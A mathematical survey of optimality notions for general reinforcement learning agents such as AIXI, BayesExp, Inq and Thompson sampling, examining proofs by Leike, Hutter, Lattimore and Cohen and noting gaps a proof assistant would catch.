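In the bandit with $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, always pulling left has value 0.5 in both environments. Pulling right once and staying there only after a win has value 0.77 in $\nu_1$ and 0.32 in the other environment, so neither policy dominates the other. With even weights, the weighted sum of value differences for "always left" is $0.5(-0.27) + 0.5(0.18) = -0.045$, so that policy is not balanced Pareto optimal. If $\nu_1$ has weight 0.1 instead, the sum is $0.135$, and no other comparison policy makes it negative.

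By linearity, the sum equals $V_\xi^{\pi} - V_\xi^{\tilde\pi}$. It is nonnegative for every $\tilde\pi$ exactly when $\pi$ has the highest starting value in the mixture. That value is the Legg–Hutter intelligence of $\pi$, so, as Leike shows, a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when its Legg–Hutter intelligence is maximal. Balanced Pareto optimality therefore also depends on the prior.

The weights also determine how much the criterion allows a rival policy to gain in one environment by doing worse in another. If the rival does worse than $\pi$ in only one environment $\lambda$, by an amount $\Delta$, then it can gain at most $\Delta\,w(\lambda)/w(\eta)$ in any other environment $\eta$. Under the prior $2^{-K}$, if the shortest programs for $\lambda$ and $\eta$ have 10 and 30 bits, the ratio is $2^{20}$. A rival that gives up a millionth of the reward in the simpler environment could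 then get a reward of 1 in the more complex one, where $\pi$ gets 0.

Leike writes that balanced Pareto optimality and Bayes optimality also coincide. Under his definitions, Bayes optimality is slightly stricter because it requires the optimal value after every history, including histories the policy never produces. A formal equivalence must either define both in terms of starting values or restrict Bayes optimality to histories the policy can produce.

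Hutter also asked when every Pareto-optimal strategy can be based on some Bayesian mixture. For agents and AIXI's class of environments, the answer depends on the lifetime. If it is finite, the indifference prior makes every policy optimal in a single universal mixture. For finite lifetimes, this result and Hutter's 2002 theorem together give a second proof of Theorem 18 that uses no separating environments.

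If the remaining discount weight never reaches 0, always pulling right is Pareto optimal but not Bayes optimal under any prior. Let $w$ be the prior weight of the environment in which the right lever always gives reward 0 and the left lever always gives reward 1. The argument that AIXI is not computable applies here too. In this environment, the mixture's predicted value for continuing to pull right falls towards 0, while the value of switching to the left lever for good is always at least $w$, so switching is eventually better.

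## The kinds of asymptotic optimality and which agents can reach them

Unlike the two kinds of Pareto optimality, asymptotic optimality rules out many policies without relying on a prior. It requires a policy's value to approach the optimal value. When the agent or the environment is random, this convergence can be defined in several ways, and an agent can meet one definition but not another.

### Four meanings of convergence

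Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $h_t$ the history before step $t$ when policy $\pi$ acts in $\mu$. The gap at step $t$ is

$$X_t = V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t),$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak notion of optimality, and Leike and colleagues list two more:

- **Strong:** with probability 1, $X_t$ tends to 0.
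- **In mean:** the expected gap $\mathbb{E}[X_t]$ tends to 0.
- **In probability:** for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that $X_t > \varepsilon$ tends to 0.
- **Weak:** with probability 1, the running average $(X_1 + \dots + X_n)/n$ tends to 0.

A single policy has to satisfy the condition in every environment of the class.

Strong optimality implies the other three. Optimality in mean and in probability are equivalent, because the gap $X_t$ is bounded: $P(X_t > \varepsilon) \le \mathbb{E}[X_t]/\varepsilon$ and $\mathbb{E}[X_t] \le \varepsilon + P(X_t > \varepsilon)$. No other implications hold. A class containing only one environment, a slot machine whose left lever always pays 0 and whose right lever always pays 1, is enough to show this with $\gamma_t = 0.9^t$.

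| When the agent pulls left | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | no | no | yes |
| With probability $1/n$ at step $2^n$ (for $n \ge 1$), then the same lever again until step $2^{n+1}$ | no | yes | no |
| With probability $1/t$ at each even step $t$, and once more right after each such pull | no | yes | yes |
| With probability $1/t$ at each step $t$, independently | yes | yes | yes |

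The first policy is an example from Leike and colleagues. Its gap is at least 0.1 just before every left pull, but those pulls become so rare that the average gap tends to 0.

Under the second policy, the probability of a left pull tends to 0, so the expected gap also tends to 0. But the sum of $1/n$ diverges, so with probability 1 the agent spends infinitely many blocks on the left lever. Each block is as long as all the time before it, so the average gap is near one half again at the end of each block spent on the left lever.

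The third and fourth policies both pull left infinitely often. Once the third has pulled left at an even step, its next pull is certain to be left too, and the gap is at least 0.1. The fourth policy's next pull is never determined in advance. Its value averages over future coin tosses, so its gap at step $t$ is at most $1/t$.

The fourth policy would become deterministic if the agent tossed all its coins before the first step and we treated the results as part of the policy. Its gap would then be at least 0.1 before every left pull, and it would no longer be strongly optimal. A formalizer must therefore define a policy as a rule that gives probabilities for the next action, not as a function with a built-in random seed.

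In Lean, the strong and in-mean notions could look like this:

```lean
def StronglyOptimal (M : Set Environment) (π : Policy) : Prop :=
  ∀ μ ∈ M, ∀ᵐ ω ∂(law μ π),
    Tendsto (fun t => gap μ π (ω.take t)) atTop (𝓝 0)

def OptimalInMean (M : Set Environment) (π : Policy) : Prop :=
  ∀ μ ∈ M,
    Tendsto (fun t => ∫ ω, gap μ π (ω.take t) ∂(law μ π)) atTop (𝓝 0)
```

Here `law μ π` is the distribution of infinite histories when π acts in μ, and `∀ᵐ` means "for almost every". The definition won't compile in Lean unless it names a distribution, but a prose statement can leave the distribution unspecified. Leike writes that Hutter's "self-optimizing" theorem, a positive result about Bayesian agents, has caused great confusion because its statement is not explicit about how the histories are generated.

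### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. His result holds for every prior, not only for specially built ones like the dogmatic prior. Leike's thesis gives the following proof.

An environment $\mu$ has two actions, "exploit" and "explore". Exploiting gives reward ½. Exploring at step $t$ gives reward 0 for $H_t(1/t)$ steps, which cover all but a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight, and then returns the agent to the start. Suppose that AIXI explored infinitely often in $\mu$. Just before each exploration, its value in $\mu$ would be at most $1/t$. As in the proof that AIXI is not computable, its value in the mixture would then fall towards 0 at those steps, while exploiting forever would always have a value of at least $w(\mu)/2$ in the mixture, where $w(\mu)$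 is the prior weight of $\mu$. An optimal policy cannot have a lower value in the mixture than this, so AIXI explores only finitely often.

Let $t_0$ be a step after the last exploration has ended. A second environment behaves like $\mu$ until $t_0$, and from then on exploring gives reward 1 forever. AIXI receives the same percepts in both environments, so it never discovers this reward. From $t_0$ on, its value stays at ½ while the optimal value is 1. AIXI therefore fails all four notions of asymptotic optimality.

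Orseau called this the "good enough effect". Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a numerical version with a small class. Action 0 always pays ½. In environment $\nu_i$, action 1 pays 0 before step $i$ and 1 from then on. In $\nu_\infty$ it never pays. The prior gives $\nu_\infty$ a weight of ½ and $\nu_i$ a weight of $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$, steps are numbered from 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Trying action 1 once at the start has value 0.5875, so the Bayesian agent does explore at first. But after a failed attempt at step 100, the posterior weight of $\nu_\infty$ is 102/103, and a further attempt is worth at most

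$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.455,$$

less than the 0.5 from action 0. The same calculation shows that a single failure at step 8 or later already ends exploration. The agent therefore makes at most nine failed attempts in its whole life, and if the true environment is $\nu_{1000}$, it may lose half the available reward forever.

Bayesian agents are asymptotically optimal in some smaller classes of environments. Hutter proved that they are strongly asymptotically optimal in ergodic finite-state Markov decision processes, where the agent can always get back to every state, provided that the effective horizon grows without bound. The growing horizon gives the agent enough time to explore everything again from scratch. Leike notes that with a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent from exploring even in these processes.

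### The impossibility theorem of 2011

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any other agent could do better in the class of all deterministic computable environments. They define a policy as a function that gives one action for each history, so it cannot randomize. They proved three negative results.

The first is that no policy is strongly optimal if the discount function is computable. The proof uses an environment $\mu$ in which the action "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. A window at step $t$ is the shortest stretch of steps starting at $t$ that holds more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. A policy that plays down through a whole window has a value of at most 3/8 when the window begins, which is at least 1/8 below the optimal value of ½. For a strongly optimal policy, there is therefore a step $T$ after which it never plays down through a whole window.

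A new environment $\nu$ agrees with $\mu$ until $T$. After that, an agent that plays down through a whole window gets a reward of 1 for the last down in that window and for every down after it. The policy never earns this reward, so it gets the same percepts in $\nu$ as in $\mu$ and its value is at most ½. Playing down forever is worth at least ¾, so the policy's value is at least ¼ below optimal at every later step.

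Determinism matters when the value drops to 3/8. A randomized policy can play "down" through infinitely many windows and still have a gap that tends to 0, as long as each further "down" remains unlikely until the agent plays it.

The proof also needs the length of a window to be computable, since otherwise $\nu$ may not belong to the class. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this in the proof, but they assume in the theorem only that $\gamma$ is computable. An algorithm for the individual weights $\gamma_t$ does not always yield one for their infinite sum $\Gamma_t$. A formal version should assume that $\Gamma_t$ is computable and require the "quarter" only approximately, because no algorithm can always decide whether one real number exceeds another. Orseau's environment needs a computable horizon for the same reason.

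The second result is that no computable policy is even weakly optimal. As in the proof about AIXI, an environment can run a copy of the policy and reward only deviations from it.

The third concerns the discount $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, for which $\Gamma_t = 1/t$. No policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal for this discount. Half of the weight remaining at step $t$ lies beyond step $2t$, so the agent has to explore from $t$ to about $2t$ to rule out a large reward further on. If each exploratory step reduces the reward by ¼, every such block lowers the running average of the agent's value by at least 1/64. A weakly optimal policy could therefore explore this way only finitely often, but it would then fail in an environment where one more block would unlock a reward of 1.

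The printed definition of that last environment mistakenly gives a reward of ½ for down before the unlocking, where the rest of the proof requires ½ for up. If the definition were entered into Lean as printed, the policy would no longer get the same percepts in both environments.

Leike cites a later generalization by Lattimore, which shows that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in all computable environments if, for some $\varepsilon$, the ratio of the effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ to $t$ does not tend to 0.

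### Agents that are weakly optimal

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter found a weakly optimal agent. It lists all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that agrees with its history. At step $t$ it also starts a burst of about $\log t$ random actions with probability $1/t$. With natural logarithms, it takes fewer than 100 exploratory steps on average in the first million. The bursts have to grow because some rewards appear only after a long sequence of unpromising actions. The horizon is fixed, so the bursts eventually cover it, and the fraction of time spent on them tends to 0.

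*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, covers finite and compact classes of arbitrary environments. An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the most favourable environment that its experience still allows. This works in a finite class of deterministic environments because an agent that gets the rewards it expected does at least as well as the best policy for the true environment. If it doesn't get them, it can rule out an environment, which can happen only finitely often. The argument can fail in an infinite class, where there may always be another environment in which a reward comes a little later.

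BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced and Leike later revised, works in stochastic environments. It usually follows the Bayes-optimal policy, but it explores for one effective horizon, $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, when the expected information gain from doing so exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$. The expected information gain is the average amount by which the posterior would move. The threshold slowly falls to 0.

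Leike's statement of the theorem assumes that $H_t(\varepsilon)$ grows monotonically and that $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$. The second condition bounds the time spent exploring. If the prior has finite entropy, the total information to gain is finite. The expected information gain in each exploration phase is at least $\varepsilon_t$, so there are at most a constant times $1/\varepsilon_t$ phases, each lasting $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. The number of phases times their length must be a vanishing fraction of $t$. A suitable threshold $\varepsilon_t$ exists whenever the effective horizon grows sublinearly.

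### From Thompson sampling to strong optimality

Thompson sampling, which commits to each sampled environment for one effective horizon, is optimal in mean. Leike and colleagues gave an example in which it is not strongly optimal.

In the environment $\nu_\infty$, action $\beta$ gives reward ½ and leaves the agent where it is. Action $\alpha$ gives reward 0 and moves the agent to a second state. From there, $\beta$ gives reward 0 and returns the agent directly to the first state, while another $\alpha$ leads to a detour with at least one more step at reward 0. The class also contains environments $\nu_1, \nu_2, \dots$, where $\nu_k$ is identical to $\nu_\infty$ up to step $k$ but then rewards taking $\alpha$ twice in a row.

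Suppose $\nu_\infty$ is the true environment. The agent can never rule out every $\nu_k$, so with probability 1 it draws one of them infinitely often and tries $\alpha$ twice. After the first $\alpha$, the optimal value is $\gamma/2$, because going back at once takes only one more step. But the agent has committed to its sample, so it takes $\alpha$ again and its value is at most $\gamma^2/2$. This gap recurs forever and is at least $(\gamma - \gamma^2)/2$, which is 0.045 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

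Like the third policy in the slot machine table, the agent fails because it decides to explore and then carries out that decision. Leike and colleagues expected that drawing a new sample at every step would give strong optimality under strong assumptions about the discount function. They left open whether any stochastic policy could achieve it in general.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, answered this with an agent called Inq, which decides anew at every step whether to explore. For each length $m$, Inq considers the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain, which they call an expedition. At each step, for every $m$ and every $k < m$, it takes the action that the $m$-step expedition begun $k$ steps ago prescribes, with probability

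$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

where $\eta > 0$ is a constant. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The upper limits on these probabilities add up to exactly 1. For $m = 3$ the limit is 1/36, so Inq deliberately completes a given three-step expedition with a probability of at most 1 in 46,656. Inq therefore has some chance of finishing any informative expedition, but it never commits to one.

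Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly optimal in all computable stochastic environments if its effective horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting. The proof has four steps:

1. With probability 1, the posterior weight of the true environment stays above some positive number.
2. Inq completes an $m$-step expedition with a probability of at least $\rho^m$, and the expected gain is then at least $\rho/\eta$. The total expected gain cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, so the sum of $\rho^{m+1}$ over time is finite and $\rho$ tends to 0.
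3. The best $m$-step expedition therefore becomes uninformative, so the mixture's predictions about every $m$-step plan converge to the truth.
4. With a bounded horizon, some fixed $m$ covers nearly all of the remaining discount weight. The total probability of exploring tends to 0, so Inq's value approaches the optimal value.

A proof assistant would reject the proof in several places. In step 1, the paper claims that the inverse posterior weight $1/w(\mu \mid h)$ is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. This fails whenever the mixture gives positive probability to a percept that is impossible in the true environment. Suppose the true environment always gives reward 1, a rival gives reward 1 or 0 with equal probability, and each has prior weight ½. The inverse weight starts at 2 and is certain to be 1.5 after one step. Its expected value can fall but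 never rise, so it is a supermartingale and the convergence theorem still applies. Leike's thesis contains the same error.

Another problem is that the set of rewards here contains all rational numbers between 0 and 1, and is therefore infinite. The proof shows that the predicted and true probabilities of each continuation converge to each other, and then sums over all continuations. With infinitely many continuations, the total difference might not shrink. The paper's bound on the relative entropy between the two distributions fixes this, because relative entropy bounds the difference for all sets of continuations at once (Pinsker's inequality).

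Step 4 has a less obvious gap. The probability of exploring tends to 0 along the history that occurs, but the value averages over all possible continuations for the next $m$ steps, and the exploration probability may be higher on some of them. Lévy's theorem on conditional expectations fills this gap. It implies that if a bounded quantity tends to 0 with probability 1, then its expected future maximum, given the history so far, also tends to 0.

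Cohen and colleagues also write that all their results hold for any prior that gives each environment in the class a positive weight. But Step 2 also requires the prior to have finite entropy, and they chose their own prior, proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$, to guarantee this.

Inq is not computable, and no computable policy can be strongly optimal in this class. Cohen and colleagues suspected that Inq would fail with an unbounded horizon, because the horizon might grow faster than the agent learns. They suspected more tentatively that no agent could succeed in that case. In small grid worlds, where they could approximate the agents, Inq did about as well as BayesExp. Both did better than Thompson sampling on the larger grid.

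### Hypotheses that fell away in citation

The 2011 impossibility theorem covers only deterministic policies, but the paper's abstract states that "no agent" can satisfy the strong notion. Leike and Hutter repeated this in 2015 in a table of optimality notions that lists strong asymptotic optimality as "impossible". This is correct under their paper's definitions, which make policies deterministic. But from the same table they concluded that weak asymptotic optimality is the only possible nontrivial notion, which is false for agents that can randomize. In 2016 Leike and colleagues restored the word "deterministic" and listed the stochastic case as an open question, and Leike's thesis emphasizes the restriction. Inq settled the question for bounded horizons in 2019.

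The 2015 paper also says that BayesExp is weakly optimal in every environment of the class, but it omits the condition, included in the 2016 paper, that the horizon grow sublinearly. Without this condition the claim is false, because the 2015 paper allows any summable discount, including $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$. BayesExp does not randomize, so with a fixed rule for ties it is a deterministic policy, and the third result of 2011 shows that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal for this discount.

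Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean and explicitly left open whether it is also weakly optimal. Both papers by Cohen, Catt and Hutter cite that work as a proof of weak optimality. The theorem does not establish this, because neither notion implies the other, as the slot machine table shows.

A Lean proof of such a claim would have to use the earlier theorem by name and prove each of its hypotheses. Lean would reject "optimal in mean" where the proof needs "weakly optimal", but it does not check the sentences in an abstract or a survey table.

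### Traps

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent's value with the best value still available from its current position. If an agent's first action destroys it and every later reward is 0 whatever the policy, the difference between these values is 0 from then on, so the agent still meets the criterion in that environment. Lattimore and Hutter noted this problem and thought it unavoidable for learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

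In 2020, Cohen and colleagues argued that asymptotic optimality drives an agent into traps. Their first theorem concerns any event $E$, such as the agent's destruction. $E$ remains accessible if, infinitely often, a recognizable situation arises in which some fixed computable plan of $k$ steps would cause $E$ with probability above some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. An environment has no "heaven" if the agent's value eventually stays below some bound less than 1. The theorem states that if a strongly optimal agent acts in such an environment, then with probability 1 either $E$ happens or $E$ stops being accessible.

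The main lemma is that the agent carries out a plan infinitely often if the opportunity keeps returning. Suppose instead that it carried out such a plan only $n$ times. A computable environment $\nu$ could behave exactly like the true one until the agent had carried out the plan $n+1$ times, and then give a reward of 1 forever. Infinitely often, the agent would be one action away from a value of 1 in $\nu$ and would not take that action, so it would not be strongly optimal in $\nu$. The agent therefore carries out the plan infinitely often, and each attempt causes $E$ with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, so $E$ eventually happens.

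The proof assumes that the agent's value in $\nu$ stays below 1 because its value in the true environment does. But an agent that randomizes may have some chance of carrying out the plan later, and since a value averages over possible futures, that chance raises its value in $\nu$. Lévy's theorem fills this gap as well, because along a history on which the agent never completes the plan again, the probability that it will do so tends to 0.

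Cohen and colleagues state a second theorem with the same conclusion for weakly optimal agents and events that remain accessible at a positive fraction of all steps. They describe the proof as nearly identical and make no assumption about the discount function, but the claim is false without one.

To see this, suppose up always gives a reward of 0.9 and down always gives 0, with $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$. Playing down twice in a row is worth at most 0.5, even if the second down unlocked a reward of 1 forever. An agent can therefore explore in random bursts, as Lattimore and Hutter's does, but without playing down twice in a row. If any percept differs from what this environment would produce, the agent switches to BayesExp and starts afresh. Such an agent is weakly optimal in every computable environment, because a second down could be valuable only just after a first, and the fraction of time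 steps that follow a down tends to zero. Yet in the original environment it never plays down twice in a row, although it could do so at every step.

The theorem does hold if the effective horizon grows without bound, because a delay of $k$ steps then loses almost no value. Under that assumption, it also covers agents that are asymptotically optimal in mean, such as Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues state separately that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in any case.

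They call an agent "incapacitated" if its destruction is no longer accessible. The word fits an advanced agent in the real world less well than it might seem, because it also covers an agent that has made itself so safe that no plan carries a fixed risk of destroying it. They acknowledge that the term would not suit a program that only plays chess.

One response is to accept an agent that stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop, given their theorem, because further exploration may not be worth the risk. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, and he gave up asymptotic optimality by never trying it. But whether AIXI stops at a sensible point depends on its prior, and a dogmatic prior can make it stop before it has learned anything.

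Another response is to assume that the environment has no traps. Much of reinforcement learning does this by considering only environments in which the agent can reach every state from any other. Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm built on this assumption may fail catastrophically when the assumption is false.

One proposed agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices. If its effective horizon is bounded, its performance in the limit is at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers tends to 0. In a simple environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor need not be an expert, but it must be trustworthy, because Mentee's exploration is only as safe as the mentor's actions. Mentee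 may also never find a reward that the mentor would not have looked for.

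## Thompson sampling: the convergence proof and the regret bound

Thompson sampling explores because it sometimes acts on a wrong guess about its environment, so it needs neither a mentor nor a separate rule for when to explore. Thompson proposed the method for bandits in 1933, and Leike and colleagues extended it to every countable class of environments that never stop. Their convergence theorem is correct for the steps at which the agent makes a new guess, although the printed proof needs repairs. The theorem as worded covers every step, which is too strong.

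### The algorithm and the theorem

The agent uses a sequence of tolerances $\varepsilon_t$ that decreases to 0. At step $t$ it draws an environment $\rho$ from its posterior. It follows $\rho$'s optimal policy $\pi_\rho^*$ for one effective horizon, $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, and then draws again. A phase consists of the steps from one draw up to the next.

The phases depend only on the discount and the tolerances, so the draw times can be listed in advance. With $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$ and $\varepsilon_t = 1/t^2$, the agent draws at steps 1, 2, 5, 10, 17, 26 and so on. A phase that starts at step $t$ lasts about $2\log_2 t$ steps. In the two-armed bandit, the agent pulls right if it draws $\nu_1$ and left if it draws $\nu_2$, and it keeps pulling that arm for the whole phase.

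Theorem 4 of the paper states that for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^{\pi_T}(h_t)\bigr] \to 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $\pi_T$ is the Thompson sampling policy and $h_t$ is the history before step $t$ when $\pi_T$ acts in $\mu$. The theorem puts no further condition on the discount. An earlier result by Ortega and Braun needed a finite class and two strong technical assumptions.

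The prior weights have to sum to exactly 1. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that if they sum to less, the draw sometimes returns no environment, and the algorithm doesn't specify what the agent should then do.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the early losses can be large. Leike and colleagues describe a class of bandits in which one safe lever always gives a reward slightly below 1, one unknown lever gives 1, and the rest give 0. Suppose the unknown lever is equally likely to be any of ten candidates, and the safe lever gives 0.9. The Bayes-optimal agent has a starting value of at least 0.9. Thompson sampling never tries the safe lever, because it is not optimal in any of the ten environments. In the first phase, it picks the right lever with probability 0.1 and otherwise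 gets no reward until the phase ends. With $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$ and a first phase of seven steps, its starting value is below 0.11.

Leike gives an intuition for the theorem in his thesis. Some environments have an optimal policy that also does well in $\mu$, so drawing one of them does no harm. Others predict more reward than the agent can get in $\mu$. If the agent draws one of those, the rewards fall short of the prediction and the environment loses weight. An environment that predicts too little reward can keep its weight while the agent follows its policy, since the rewards may match the prediction. It loses weight when the agent draws one of the first kind instead and earns more than it predicted.

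Leike considers this argument easy to make precise for deterministic environments. In stochastic ones, a disappointing reward may just be bad luck, so the actual proof compares probability distributions.

### Posteriors settle and predictions merge

The proof starts from the fact that the posterior weight of each environment is a martingale under the mixture $\xi$. In the bandit with even weights, a right pull wins with probability 0.5 under the mixture. The weight of $\nu_1$ then moves from 0.5 to 0.8 after a win or to 0.2 after a loss, and the average of these is 0.5 again. In general, the expected next weight is

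$$\sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\; w(\nu \mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e \mid ha)}{\xi(e \mid ha)} = w(\nu \mid h)\sum_e \nu(e \mid ha) = w(\nu \mid h).$$

The last equality holds only if the percept probabilities add up to 1, so this is the step that fails for semimeasures.

A nonnegative martingale converges with probability 1. Here this means probability 1 under the mixture, but the same holds under $\mu$. The mixture gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it, so an event with probability 0 under the mixture also has probability 0 under $\mu$.

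The next step compares predictions using the total variation distance $D(P, Q)$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. Let $\nu^\pi$ be the distribution over histories when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$. By a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the predictions of $\mu^\pi$ and $\xi^\pi$ "merge", meaning that the distance between them, given the history so far, tends to 0 with probability 1, even for events that concern the entire infinite future.

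Merging concerns only what happens if the agent keeps following $\pi$. A bandit player who always pulls the left lever has perfectly merged predictions from the start but never learns anything about the right lever.

Leike and colleagues measure the remaining disagreement by the posterior average

$$F(h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\, D(\nu^\pi, \xi^\pi \mid h).$$

Their Lemma 5 states that the expected value of $F$ under $\mu$ tends to 0. The proof switches to the mixture and back:

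$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[F(h_t)] \le \frac{1}{w(\mu)}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi[F(h_t)] = \frac{1}{w(\mu)} \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, \mathbb{E}_\nu\bigl[D(\nu^\pi, \xi^\pi \mid h_t)\bigr].$$

This part of the proof needs no correction. Each expectation on the right tends to 0 by merging. The whole sum does too, because distances never exceed 1 and the weights have a finite sum.

### From similar predictions to similar values

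If two distributions over the next $n$ steps are within distance $d$ of each other, the expected discounted rewards over those steps differ by at most $d$. So if $\mu$ and $\rho$ predict nearly the same, the policy that is optimal in $\rho$ should do well in $\mu$:

$$V_\mu^{*} = V_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*} \approx V_\rho^{\pi_\mu^*} \le V_\rho^{*} = V_\rho^{\pi_\rho^*} \approx V_\mu^{\pi_\rho^*}.$$

The two approximations need $\mu$ and $\rho$ to agree about what happens under $\pi_\mu^*$ and under $\pi_\rho^*$. Merging provides agreement only under $\pi_T$, the policy that the agent follows. Because the agent draws its policy at random, it has some chance of following $\pi_\mu^*$, so the disagreement under $\pi_T$ is at least that chance times the disagreement under $\pi_\mu^*$.

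Leike and colleagues want this for every step $t$, including steps in the middle of a phase. One effective horizon from such a step extends beyond the next draw. They therefore consider the case in which the agent draws the same environment $\nu$ twice in a row, at steps $t_0$ and $t_1$. For every continuation $x$ of the history $h$, they use the bound

$$\pi_T(x \mid h) \;\ge\; w(\nu \mid h_{t_0})\, w(\nu \mid h_{t_1})\, \pi_\nu^*(x \mid h),$$

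where $\pi(x \mid h)$ is the product of the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to the actions in $x$. They replace both weights by $w_{\min}$, the smallest posterior weight that any environment in a suitable finite set ever has. The distance between $\mu$ and $\rho$ under $\pi_\nu^*$ is then at most $1/w_{\min}^2$ times their distance under $\pi_T$, which is small. They conclude that with high probability, the agent's value is close to optimal.

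### Four steps that a proof assistant would question

The first problem is the order of the constants in the proof. The proof starts with a $\delta$ so small that the posterior weight of $\mu$ always stays above $4\delta$, but no fixed $\delta$ works for every history. In the bandit, ten losses in a row on the right lever reduce the weight of $\nu_1$ to about one in a million, and this can happen even if $\nu_1$ is the true environment. The constant $w_{\min}$ also depends on the infinite history. Lean would reject a constant that depends on a history introduced later.

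The repair is to choose fixed constants that work for most histories. When $\mu$ is the true environment, the inverse of its posterior weight is a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the weight ever falls to a fraction $c$ of its prior value is at most $c$.

The proof also needs a finite set of environments that holds nearly all of the posterior weight from some point on. Leike and colleagues infer this from the convergence of the posterior. Convergence of each environment's weight separately isn't enough, because posterior weight could keep moving to environments further down an infinite list. The same kind of inequality rules this out. If the environments outside a finite set have total prior weight $q$, the probability under $\mu$ that their posterior weight ever reaches $\delta$ is at most $q/(\delta\, w(\mu))$. A formalizer can choose the finite set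 before the interaction starts, making it large enough that $q$ is small.

Another step in the proof goes from $F$ tending to 0 in mean to $F$ being small, with high probability, at all late steps simultaneously. Convergence in mean only guarantees that $F$ is small with high probability at each late step separately, which is also why optimality in mean does not imply strong optimality. The stronger claim about $F$ is true, because merging happens with probability 1 and the limits of the posterior weights sum to 1. But the proof doesn't need it, since the theorem is also about each step separately.

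The third problem is the inference from a bound on probabilities to a bound on distances. If $P \ge \tfrac12 A$ and $Q \ge \tfrac12 B$ for every outcome, it doesn't follow that $D(P,Q) \ge \tfrac12 D(A,B)$. For example, let $A$ be a coin that always lands heads, $B$ one that always lands tails, and $P$ and $Q$ both a fair coin. Then $D(A,B) = 1$ but $D(P,Q) = 0$.

The printed proof makes this inference without comment, and it happens to be valid there because both distributions involve the same policy. The distance over the next $n$ steps is

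$$D(\mu^\pi, \rho^\pi \mid h) = \frac12 \sum_x \pi(x \mid h)\,\bigl|\mu(x \mid h) - \rho(x \mid h)\bigr|,$$

where $x$ runs over the continuations of that length, and $\mu(x \mid h)$ is the product of the probabilities that $\mu$ gives to the percepts in $x$. The policy appears only as a nonnegative factor. If $\pi_T(x \mid h) \ge c\,\pi_\nu^*(x \mid h)$ for every $x$, the distance under $\pi_T$ is at least $c$ times the distance under $\pi_\nu^*$. This needs to be a separate lemma in a formal proof.

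Finally, $w_{\min}$ bounds the weight of $\nu$ only along the history that actually occurs, while the distance sums over all continuations. On some of them, the weight may fall below $w_{\min}$ before the next draw, and the bound with $w_{\min}^2$ then fails. For example, the weight drops to 0 after a percept to which $\nu$ assigns probability 0.

One can try to save the bound by excluding the continuations on which the weight of $\nu$ falls by more than half before the next draw. Because the posterior converges, Lévy's theorem implies that the probability of these continuations tends to 0 when the agent follows $\pi_T$, so excluding them reduces the distance by an amount that also tends to 0. On the remaining continuations, the weight of $\nu$ at the next draw is at least half its current value.

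These four problems are gaps in the written argument and do not refute the theorem. But this repair does not fix another flaw in the two-draw bound, which uses the weight that $\nu$ had at the last draw. The agent has acted since then, and its actions carry information about which environment it drew. For example, a bandit player who has pulled left in the current phase cannot have drawn $\nu_1$, so the probability that this player is now following the optimal policy for $\nu_1$ is 0, whatever weight $\nu_1$ had at the draw.

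Wyeth and colleagues make the issue visible by rewriting Thompson sampling as a rule that gives the probability of each individual action. Their formula multiplies the weight of each environment by the probability that its optimal policy would have produced the actions since the last draw. Leike's thesis repeats the 2016 proof almost word for word, including all these steps.

### A proof for the steps at which the agent draws

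None of these difficulties arises at a draw. The phase that begins there covers a full effective horizon, so a single draw is enough, and the agent has not yet acted on it. For continuations within the phase,

$$\pi_T(x \mid h) = \sum_\rho w(\rho \mid h)\,\pi_\rho^*(x \mid h)$$

holds exactly. Every weight belongs to the current history, so no bound over the future is necessary.

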